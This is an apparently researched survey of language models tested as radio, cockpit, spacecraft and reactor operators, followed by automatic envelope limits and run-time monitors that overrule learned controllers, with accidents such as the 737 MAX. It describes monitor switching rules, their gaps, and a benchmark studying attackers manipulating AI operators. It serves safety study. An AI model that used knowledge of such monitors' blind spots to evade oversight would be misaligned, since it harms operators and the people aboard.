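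Simple checks could catch many of these errors. Neither KLM 88 nor the aircraft from the other airline was on the list of flights expected nearby, so a few lines of conventional code could have rejected both answers. Similar code could check that a frequency is in use or that a route point exists. These checks would not catch the error if the model chose the wrong aircraft from those nearby, or a wrong but plausible height.

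The language model took between 2.6 and 3.8 seconds per call on two powerful processors, and speech recognition would add to that. If a read-back is delayed by several seconds on a busy frequency, the controller may repeat the call or another pilot may start talking. Smaller models are faster but did worse. Google's Gemma 3, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters as Llama, scored 0.70 under the stricter scoring, compared with Llama's 0.91. Training on about 350 examples raised Gemma's score to 0.81.

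Mekerishvili labelled all the examples herself, and the speech came from a simulator, without the static and interruptions of a real radio. But she could not use the strongest commercial models, and language models have improved since, so today's best systems could well beat her scores on clean transcripts. They would gain less on noisy ones, because a language model cannot recover a digit that the speech recogniser has replaced with another plausible digit.

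### Merlin's system answers the radio

By 2026, Merlin's system could do more than it had in Alaska. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a flight from Quonset State Airport in Rhode Island with a reporter and a test pilot in the front seats. A person playing an air traffic controller radioed instructions, and the system replied in a computerised voice. The aircraft began turning to its new course only after the test pilot said "Authorize".

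The demonstration covered most of the steps from hearing the call to making the turn, but a person approved the command before the aircraft carried it out. This was a sensible safeguard, because the pilot heard the same call and could stop a misunderstanding. It also means the turn does not show that the system can safely follow controllers by itself. A mock controller may also have spoken more clearly than a real one, and may not have been handling other aircraft.

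CNN does not say how many instructions the system received, how many it misunderstood, or how often pilots refused to authorise a command during the hundreds of test flights Merlin says it has made.

### Language models as controllers

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models could follow a radio conversation well enough to reply as the controller. They transcribed the radio calls from a real sightseeing flight in a small Cessna around San Francisco Bay, which gave them 36 exchanges. They gave each model the pilot's calls one at a time and compared its replies with those of the real controllers.

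The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six smaller ones that anyone can download. The researchers tried five sets of instructions, from a short description of the job to a long list of rules. They also tested whether it helped to show the model a transcript of another flight, and to replace the model's earlier replies with the real controllers' words. With three attempts at each combination, this came to 540 conversations.

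One of their scores, ROUGE-L, measures how many words a reply shares with the real one in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best result was 0.31, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with both kinds of help. That is low, but a reply can differ from the real one and still be correct, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.5, rate 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. On average, the replies scored about 4.1 for using call signs properly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. Even GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall rating, scored 2.86 for correctness.

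A human expert who rated 180 of the replies was more generous, giving them 3.79 for correctness compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89, but also found correctness to be their weakest point. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, which may have brought the two sets of scores closer. The 4,500 replies were the ones most like the real controllers', so the average reply was probably worse than these scores suggest.

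Adding rules eventually made the models less useful. With the longest list of rules, they often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each "Roger" then became part of the conversation and made another more likely. In one run, a model fell into this pattern and failed to pass the pilot on to the next airport's controllers. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real ones, it gave the correct instruction and radio frequency. But the real replies contained winds and pressure settings, and the models began adding made-up figures of the same kind.

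The test was somewhat unfair because the models had no radar picture, weather report or list of other traffic. A human controller without these could not have known many of the right answers either, but a good one would have said so instead of inventing a wind speed. Ghazanfari and colleagues think that live information would help more than further work on the instructions, and that language models should stay out of the control loop for now. They also warn that fluent but wrong replies are dangerous, because people use fluency to judge how closely to check what they hear. The same risk would apply to read-backs from an AI system in the cockpit, since a controller might not notice one wrong digit in a confident reply.

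### Spoken corrections in surgery

SRT-H, a control system for a surgical robot developed at Johns Hopkins University, has two learned parts. The first uses camera images to choose the next action, which it expresses as a short instruction in words. The second turns that instruction and the images into movements of the robot's arms. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a surgeon can step in and tell the robot, for example, to move its left arm slightly to the left.

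The developers described their trials in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery, one stage of a gallbladder removal, on eight gallbladders taken from pigs. It succeeded all eight times without human intervention. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The result is also weak evidence of how well the robot follows speech, since no surgeon corrected it during those operations.

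The organs were not in living animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and the robot worked more slowly than a human surgeon. Spoken corrections are also easier to use in an operating room than over the radio. The surgeon talks to only one robot, can see at once whether it has understood, and can repeat the instruction after it has moved a few millimetres. A controller who tells an aircraft to turn left may have to wait several seconds for the radar to show which way it went.

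## Language models as operators in simulators

In the radio tests, language models only had to work out what a pilot or controller wanted, or what to say in reply. Researchers have also connected them to the controls of simulated spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear reactors. In some of these tests the model steered, while in others it planned, operated switches, gave advice or only answered questions. A good result in one of these jobs is weak evidence that a model would do well in the others.

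### How text can operate a vehicle

A language model cannot read a gauge or push a lever, so ordinary software has to do both. The software sends the model a message containing the vehicle's measurements and the goal, and the model replies with a command in a fixed format. The software checks the format, passes the command to the controls, and repeats the process with new measurements.

*Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) used this loop to steer a spacecraft in a video game known for its realistic orbits. Each message to the model listed the time, the spacecraft's mass and fuel, and the positions and velocities of the spacecraft and its target. The model output a word for each direction, such as "forward", "left" and "up", and the software fired the thrusters accordingly.

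The models in this study were poor at arithmetic with large numbers. The software therefore calculated which way the spacecraft was moving relative to its target and added the answer to the message, so conventional code did some of the navigation.

### What a slow reply costs

The vehicle keeps moving while the model generates its answer. In the Kerbal study, Meta's Llama 3 took 8.6 seconds on average to reply, or about 3.4 seconds after extra training. A light aircraft flying at 100 knots would travel about 440 metres during the longer delay and 175 metres during the shorter one.

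Overshooting is often a bigger problem than the distance the aircraft travels between commands. Suppose the aircraft is banked 20 degrees to the left and the model commands a roll to the right at 10 degrees a second. The wings will be level after two seconds, but the next command arrives only after 3.4 seconds, when the aircraft is banked 14 degrees to the right. The model then commands a roll to the left, which may overshoot as well. An autopilot that recalculates 20 times a second would overshoot by about half a degree. The model could instead command a roll lasting exactly two seconds, but nothing would correct for a gust during that time.

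This is why most designs leave balance and steering to a conventional autopilot. If the model's command to "fly heading 090 at 3,000 feet" arrives 3.4 seconds late, the aircraft turns 175 metres further along, which is usually harmless. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes such a system, in which several language models commanded a simulated drone through the same interface. The researchers judged each flight by the heights and positions the drone actually reached, not by the model's own report. They ran most missions only five times per model and warned against using the results to rank models. A model that succeeded all five times could still have a failure rate of 45%.

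Planning ahead of time avoids the delay. In *AstroAgentBench* (2026), language-model agents write plans for space missions, and a separate program checks whether each plan is feasible and scores it. JPL used Claude in a similar way for the Perseverance drives, and engineers had hours to check the route.

### Chasing a spacecraft

The Kerbal study is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Llama 3. The model had to steer a spacecraft as close as possible to another, which fled at full thrust whenever the first came near. The table gives the closest approach in this scenario. The averages exclude failed runs, such as those in which the model's command was unreadable.

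| Controller | Average closest approach | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Naive program | 225 m | 225 m |
| GPT-3.5, basic instructions | 200 m | 178 m |
| GPT-3.5, trained on two games by a human | 160 m | 132 m |
| Llama 3, no extra training | 141 m | 53 m |
| Conventional predictive controller | 48 m | 18 m |
| Simple rule-based bot | 36 m | 34 m |
| Llama 3, trained on 25 flights by the bot | 29 m | 14 m |
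| GPT-3.5, shown a worked example | 22 m | 6 m |
| Human player | 6 m | 6 m |

With only basic instructions, GPT-3.5 failed in 37% of runs, mostly because it called the thruster function incorrectly. It had no failed runs when it was also given one worked example, which showed how to reason from the direction of motion to a choice of thrusters and how to write the command. The team's entries came second in two editions of a public competition.

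The trained Llama got closer to the target than the bot it had learned from, but it scored worse overall. The competition's score also counts speed at the closest point, fuel and time, and lower is better. The bot's best score was 64 and Llama's was 184. Llama replied slowly, so it missed small corrections and had to use more fuel to make up for them. Even its slowest closest approach was a fly-past at 18 metres a second, whereas a capsule may close on a docking port at 10 centimetres a second.

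Carrasco and colleagues also harmed the results by giving the GPT models a mistaken hint to accelerate towards the target. Those models tended to keep accelerating and overshoot it, whereas a person might have noticed that the hint was not working.

No one appears to have published a repeat of this pursuit test with the leading models of 2026. These models would probably write far fewer invalid commands and do better arithmetic. It is less clear whether they would fly better, because the strongest models often take longer to answer.

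### Rewriting the rules between flights

One way to avoid the delay is to have a fast model fly and a slower, stronger model revise its instructions between flights. Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GUIDE*, using the same game. The fast model had to approach one spacecraft while avoiding a second that guarded it. After each batch of flights, the stronger model reviewed the recordings and rewrote the plain-language rules that the fast model would use in the next batch. Some rules applied only in certain situations, such as when the guard was close.

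The most useful rule was to stop pursuing the target when the guard closed in, thrust sideways to get away, and then resume. The table compares the best list of rules in each scenario with a simple program that always steered straight for the target. The score combines distance from the target with closeness to the guard.

| What the guard did | Simple program | Language model with its best rules |
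|---|---|---|
| Chased the attacker | 37,000 | 72,000 |
| Switched between chasing and defending | 16,000 | 85,000 |
| Blocked the way to the target | 29,200,000 | 51,000 |
| Defended the target | 16,200,000 | 35,000 |

Lower scores are better, so the simple program won when the guard gave chase and lost badly when the guard stayed near the target. The size of the very bad scores is uncertain, because the language model without its learned rules averaged 22.8 million against the blocking guard, which is higher than the published formula allows at the distances reported.

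The results probably overstate the language model's ability, because Carrasco and colleagues tried several lists of rules in each scenario and reported the best. A list can score highest partly by luck, and later lists were often worse. Jain and Linares guarded against such luck by retraining their docking controller and by undoing their research agent's changes one at a time to see which had mattered.

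A fairer comparison would also have included the simple program with one extra line to make it dodge the guard. If that program did as well as the language model, the model's contribution would be discovering the rule, and conventional code could do the flying.

### Claude writes an autopilot for a Cessna

An experimenter asked Anthropic's Claude to fly a Cessna 172 between two airports on the Chinese island of Hainan in the flight simulator X-Plane 12. *Claude Takes the Controls* (2026), a summary of the experimenter's post published on 14 April, reports that Claude could read the simulator's data and screenshots, and write and change a Python program that moved the controls.

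The first attempts ended in crashes. In one, the program pulled up too hard and the aircraft stalled. Claude was also slow to interpret the screenshots and data and to correct the aircraft's path. It then replaced its complicated control program with a simpler one that made corrections in proportion to the error, and it limited how quickly the controls could move. On the third attempt the aircraft took off smoothly, climbed and cruised, though it overshot some of its target altitudes. The summary describes an approach to landing but no completed landing.

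Claude wrote a conventional autopilot and adjusted it during the flight instead of steering the aircraft from moment to moment, a sensible approach given its slowness. But it learned by crashing, which is only possible in a simulator. This was one informal experiment, so it shows that such a flight is possible but not how often it would succeed.

### Predicting what the aircraft will do next

A pilot has to anticipate where the aircraft will be in a few seconds. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 41 language models without having them fly. The researchers recorded 708 segments of real flights by two types of light aircraft around an airport, gave each model the recent measurements, and asked it to predict the aircraft's next position and attitude (its tilt and heading).

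A specialised forecasting program had an average error of 7.0, compared with 11.3 to 13.6 for the language models. The error combines several kinds of measurement, so it has no simple unit and is useful only for comparing methods. The language models did reasonably well in the cruise, but their errors rose above 13 in the climb and on the approach, when the aircraft is closest to the ground and its speed, height and attitude all change together. The forecasting program's error stayed below 8 in those phases.

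Wu and colleagues report that the language models followed instructions 86% to 89% of the time, which the forecasting program cannot do. In this test, following instructions mostly meant filling in every field with a valid value in the right format, not obeying a pilot or controller. One small model's answers were perfectly formatted, but less than 1% of them had valid values. Another predicted accurately when it answered, but gave a complete answer less than 3% of the time.

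Worked examples made the predictions more accurate. Asking the model to reason about the physics first helped more with safety, cutting predictions outside the aircraft's safe limits by about a quarter. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

The best evidence on recent models comes from *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 language models as second pilot in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper. The model read instruments and set switches, levers and target speeds, while an imaginary captain handled the flight path. The 73 tasks included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not come down.

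The simulator changes its hidden conditions only when the model takes the right steps. To put out a fire, for example, the model has to switch off the power, close the vents, use the extinguisher and then check whether the warning has gone. It cannot just declare the fire out. To succeed, it must complete every required step without breaking a safety rule, and breaking one counts as failure even if the model later corrects the mistake. Each model attempted each task three times. The table shows six of the 12.

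| Model | Attempts fully successful | Tasks done correctly all three times | Attempts that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 9.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 20.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than its headline score suggests. It achieved the essential result of the procedure in about 97% of attempts, and most of its failures came from omitting a less important step. But those steps still matter in an emergency, and the model did not perform them reliably. In 88% of the cases where it omitted a step, it had carried out that step in another attempt at the same task.

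Performance also varied widely between emergencies. GPT-5.6 Sol handled engine failures in the Piper almost perfectly, but fully succeeded in only 14 of 30 attempts to deal with an electrical fire in the Cessna. Nine of the other models never succeeded at this task. Although GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model overall, it succeeded in only one of 12 attempts when an engine caught fire in the Piper, while Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in eight.

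Some mistakes came from reasoning that sounds right but contradicts the aircraft's handbook. For an engine fire in the Piper, the handbook calls for opening the cowl flap, a small door that lets air out of the engine compartment, but several models closed it to starve the fire of air. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery ready for use, so the fire kept burning. It checked the fire warning five times, decided the light might just need a reset, opened the vents and turned the power back on.

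Yuan and colleagues did not give the models the emergency checklists, so the models had to work from memory. Pilots memorise only the most urgent steps and read the rest. A model given the right checklist would probably omit fewer steps, so these scores may underestimate how well a well-designed assistant would perform. There is also no score for human pilots on the same tasks, which makes it hard to judge how good 72.6% is.

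It is easier to test whether a model knows aviation rules than whether it can use them. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions, about half of them on airport ground operations. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly, up from a best score of about 75% in early 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 79.0% correctly. A small group of aviation professionals at a conference scored around 95% on some of the questions, in uncontrolled conditions.

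The true gap between models and experts may be smaller, because some of the official answers were wrong. When nearly all the models agreed on a different answer, Brooker and Hughes checked the regulations, corrected two errors and marked other questions for review. The models showed the same weakness on another question as on the engine fire. Nearly every model answered that safety cones go at a parked aircraft's wingtips, which is common practice, but the manual requires one under the tail. Brooker and Hughes do not propose using language models for safety-critical work, and a multiple-choice score would be poor grounds for doing so.

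### A copilot that looks things up

Researchers at Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI assistant that searches the aircraft's checklists and manuals instead of relying on memory. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026), the assistant runs on an iPad and returns guidance within seconds when a pilot notices a problem, such as a warning light. It does not control any part of the aircraft.

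The team first used a full-motion simulator to stage failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. Then 24 test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers measured workload, decisions and how well the pilots diagnosed faults that were hard to interpret.

Having the same pilots fly both ways is a good design because it largely cancels out differences in skill. The assistant could still look better than it is if pilots usually had it on their second flight, after some practice. In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results, and they do not appear to have published them since. The most useful figure would be how often pilots followed wrong advice, since an assistant that saves a few seconds on most faults could still be dangerous if it presented the wrong page as the right one.

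### Reactor control rooms

Nuclear power stations, like aircraft, have alarms, long procedures and little tolerance for error. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model, with 360 million parameters, to move the control rods of a simulated reactor. Given a desired power level, the model wrote out the rod movements, and a physics simulator calculated the result.

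The reactor ended within 1% of the desired power in 6% of tests when the model was trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% when it was trained on 100,000. The best version never missed by more than 10% in about 2,000 tests, which suggests a rate of such misses below roughly 1 in 670 under the conditions tested.

The model did control the simulated reactor, but its task was a single adjustment while the reactor was working normally. Lee and colleagues say their results do not cover faulty sensors or abnormal operation, and they see the model as one part of a system with separate monitoring. The small model is also closer to a purpose-built controller than to a chatbot, so its success is not evidence that a general-purpose model could run a reactor.

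General-purpose models have mostly assisted operators. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), GPT-4o answers operators' questions about a test rig, such as whether raising the power would be safe. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a system tested with a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. Its language-model agents help the operator find the right procedure and the matching on-screen controls, while a separate learned program diagnoses the fault from 33 measurements. *NRT-Bench* (2026) uses language models as the operators, but mainly to study whether attackers can manipulate them, and its simplified plant contains no data from a real one.

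### From the simulator to a real machine

Failures in a simulator are better evidence about how a model would perform on real machines than successes are. Leaving the battery on during an electrical fire would be just as wrong in a real Cessna, but a model that completes the procedure in a simulator could still fail in a real aircraft because of conditions the simulator left out.

The most important omission in Yuan and colleagues' cockpit is time, because nothing happens there while the model generates a reply. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 13 replies per task, which would take about 40 seconds at three seconds each. A Cessna 172 without engine power loses roughly 750 feet a minute, so it would descend about 500 feet in that time. That hardly matters at 8,000 feet, but an aircraft whose engine fails just after take-off could have no more height than that. The captain would be gliding the aircraft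 meanwhile, but might have to land before the model had finished.

The simulators also supply accurate measurements. The Kerbal models received the exact position of both spacecraft, and the simulated cockpit had no broken gauges. A real crew may have to decide whether to trust a gauge, and can use clues that are not in the data, such as vibration or the smell of smoke.

Large language models usually run in data centres, so an aircraft would need a working radio link to use one. A smaller model could run on board, but small models did much worse in the cockpit test, and the one in ASTREA could take minutes to answer. The aircraft would also need something to keep it level if the model stopped responding.

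## Automatic limits that overrule the operator

Software on many aircraft already blocks or overrides a pilot's command when a measurement such as speed, tilt or height reaches a set limit. This is conventional automation, which does not understand why a command is dangerous. Engineers have begun to put similar limits on controllers trained with machine learning.

### Envelope protection on Airbus airliners

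In an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers also apply envelope protection, which limits how the pilot can maneuver the aircraft. With the flaps retracted, the pilot cannot pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, raise the nose more than 30 degrees, lower it more than 15 degrees or bank more than 67 degrees, however far the stick moves.

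Another limit prevents stalls. A wing produces more lift as its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) increases, but beyond a certain angle the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls, losing lift. Suppose a pilot sees a hill ahead and pulls the stick all the way back. The computers raise the nose until the angle of attack is just below the stalling angle, then hold it there. The pilot gets nearly all the lift the wing can safely provide and doesn't have to judge the angle.

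An Airbus pilot cannot get past these limits by pulling harder. On the Boeing 777, the control column becomes heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed it. Airbus's design protects better against a pilot's panicked inputs, while Boeing's lets the pilot overstress the aircraft to avoid hitting something.

If enough sensors or computers fail, an Airbus switches to simpler control rules that drop most of the hard limits. This reduces the risk of the computers acting on bad data, but it removes the protection when the crew is already dealing with a failure.

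### How Auto GCAS pulls a fighter out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged jets into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or fixate on a target. Lockheed Martin, which co-developed the system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

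The computer repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery, and compares this path with a stored map of ground heights, plus a safety margin. If the path clears the ground, the computer does nothing, because the pilot still has time to act. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5g, five times the force of gravity, until the jet is sure to clear the ground. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any point.

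To find out how late an automatic recovery could start, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting rule, a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the jet's last chance to avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

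The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. The system does not activate during landing or mid-air refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when equipment it depends on has failed. Pilots can turn it off or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying.

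In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, levelling off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Saves and unwanted activations

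The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division repeated those figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is also due to begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

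Counting saves involves some judgement. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. The Air Force Safety Center recognises all three F-22 saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, in Alaska in June 2020. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot pulled up himself. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot was disoriented and, without the warning, would probably have gone below his minimum height or hit the water.

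Testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures before the system entered service, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters. The rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 560 recoveries under the conditions tested. The last test flight included low flying among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to check for unwanted activations, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

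There appears to be no published rate of unwanted Auto-GCAS activations in service. Researchers who surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018 noted that activations outside testing were largely unknown, according to slides hosted by the National Academies. This is a serious gap because one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and blamed its faults on hardware. It also found that a display cue that let pilots anticipate an activation could change how they flew. They might, for example, start using the cue to judge how low they could safely go.

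### Run-time monitors around a learned controller

A run-time monitor can overrule a controller, much as Auto GCAS can overrule a pilot. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) credits to Sha and colleagues. The architecture has an unverified main controller, a simple verified backup, and a rule for switching between them.

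*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup does not need to be able to do the main controller's job. For example, a learned controller might fly a whole delivery route, while its backup can only level the wings and climb. Engineers can also retrain the main controller without verifying the monitor again.

The switching rule has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose a drone must stay at least 1,000 feet above the ground, and its learned controller has put it into a descent of 100 feet per second. The backup takes one second to respond, during which the drone loses 100 feet. The backup then slows the descent by 25 feet per second every second, so the drone takes four more seconds to level off. It descends at an average of 50 feet per second during that time and loses another 200 feet. The monitor therefore has to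 switch to the backup at 1,300 feet.

For a descent rate v, a response time t and a pull-up acceleration a, the height lost is:

v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

| Descent rate | Lost before the backup responds | Lost during the pull-up | Height at which to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 feet per second | 50 feet | 50 feet | 1,100 feet |
| 100 feet per second | 100 feet | 200 feet | 1,300 feet |
| 200 feet per second | 200 feet | 800 feet | 2,000 feet |

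A real monitor needs extra margin. If it checks the height ten times a second, the drone in the middle row can fall another 10 feet between checks. Wind and measurement errors increase the margin needed.

The calculation also depends on the drone performing as expected. If ice on the wings halved the pull-up acceleration, the drone in the middle row would lose 500 feet instead of 300 and level off at 800 feet, well below the floor. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model it is based on. They also say that having a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. If the controller kept diving at the floor, the monitor might keep the drone from ever hitting the ground, but the drone would not complete its deliveries.

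Engineers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. According to Phan and colleagues, the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional Simplex design. They designed a version that can retrain the neural network and return control to it. Auto GCAS returns control once the jet is clear of the ground. If control returns too early, the main controller may keep repeating its mistake and the backup may have to keep stepping in.

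*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers need not always verify the backup in advance. The method instead checks the backup's commands during operation, so the backup can be a neural network. The researchers proved the method safe under their assumptions and applied it to modelled groups of F-16s, where it prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

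### A flight test with a learned controller

Collins Aerospace and Boeing have tested a run-time monitor around a neural network that steers an aircraft away from other traffic. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the set-up, which used one test aircraft and one intruder aircraft. When the two came into conflict, the network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a plan to resolve it. The monitor predicted both aircraft's paths, checked whether each plan would keep them far enough apart, and chose which to follow.

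The demonstrations covered encounters from different directions, a moving storm cell and a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective. The defective network was a useful test because there is little evidence that a monitor works if it never has to reject a plan. Assured Autonomy, the project's website, describes a similar demonstration with a Boeing system for automatic taxiing, in which the monitor intervened after a simulated defect.

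A separate mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network showed why such a monitor is worth having. The network always turned away from an intruder that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but in at least one case it did not turn away from an intruder approaching at the minimum distance. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this.

Cofer says in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that the monitor was used in flight to guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour. That guarantee can cover only the behaviour the monitor measures. Cofer's 2023 slides don't give the number of encounters, switches or unnecessary switches. The test therefore shows, like the X-62A flights, that the arrangement can work in the air, but not how reliably.

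Monitored learned controllers have flown on smaller machines too. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to stand in for spacecraft. Uncrewed aircraft also have an industry standard for limiting the behaviour of complex software in this way, which Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies to learned components.

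### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

In two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, software meant to make the aircraft safer repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the angle of attack was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

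MCAS could move the tail for nearly ten seconds at a time. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still showed a high angle. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly brought it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to stop the dive.

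Indonesian investigators found that the sensor had probably been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and that Lion Air's maintenance staff had not caught the error. They also criticised Boeing's reliance on one sensor, its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals. The aircraft had developed the same fault on a flight the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting the electrical power to the tail adjustment, and the crew did so and completed the flight.

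The Ethiopian crew also cut the power. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back with the manual wheel, and they restored the power. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS for the crash. The American and French accident investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part, but said the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions. They also disputed its explanation of the sensor's failure, which the Americans attributed to an impact, most likely with a bird.

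Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, until the FAA approved a revised design in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can move the tail only as far as the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. The FAA also required new simulator training.

These changes made MCAS more like Auto GCAS, which was already designed not to act when supporting equipment had failed. The original MCAS had a sensible rule for when to push the nose down, but no way to distinguish a high angle of attack from a false reading by a broken sensor.

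### Qantas Flight 72

More sensors do not solve the problem if the software combines their readings badly. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his stick, but this seemed to have no effect at first. The aircraft lost 650 feet before he recovered, and less than three minutes later the nose dropped again. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

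The A330 has three units that supply its computers with flight data. One had begun sending brief false spikes, including an angle of attack of about 50 degrees when the real angle was about 2. The computers were supposed to ignore a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended could get through. When that happened, the envelope protection reacted as though the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down.

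The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) never established why the unit sent the spikes. It found that the flaw in the computers' software had led to a dive on only this flight in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the closely related A340s. A flaw that rare would be almost impossible to find by test flying. Airbus rewrote the software so that this pattern of spikes could no longer cause a dive.

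Comparing three sensors does not help if two fail in the same way. In November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze in similar positions on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. They later switched off some of the data units to disable the automatic protection that had lowered the nose, then flew on to Munich.

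### Dangerous commands that break no limit

Automatic limits can stop a command only if it would take a measured quantity past a boundary. If a pilot starts to take off while another aircraft is on the runway, the speed, angle and engine power are all normal, so envelope protection does not intervene. It would also let a crew shut down the working engine after the other one failed, because the same command would be correct if the fault were on the other side.

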